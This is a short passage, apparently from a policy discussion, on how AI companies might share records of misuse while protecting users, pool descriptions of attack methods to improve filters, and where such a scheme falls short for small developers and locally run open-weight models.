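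Companies could limit the damage by sharing only confirmed cases, deleting records quickly and letting users appeal. They could also help each other improve their filters by sharing descriptions of attack methods without naming users. Small developers might struggle to afford a compulsory scheme, and it would not cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers.
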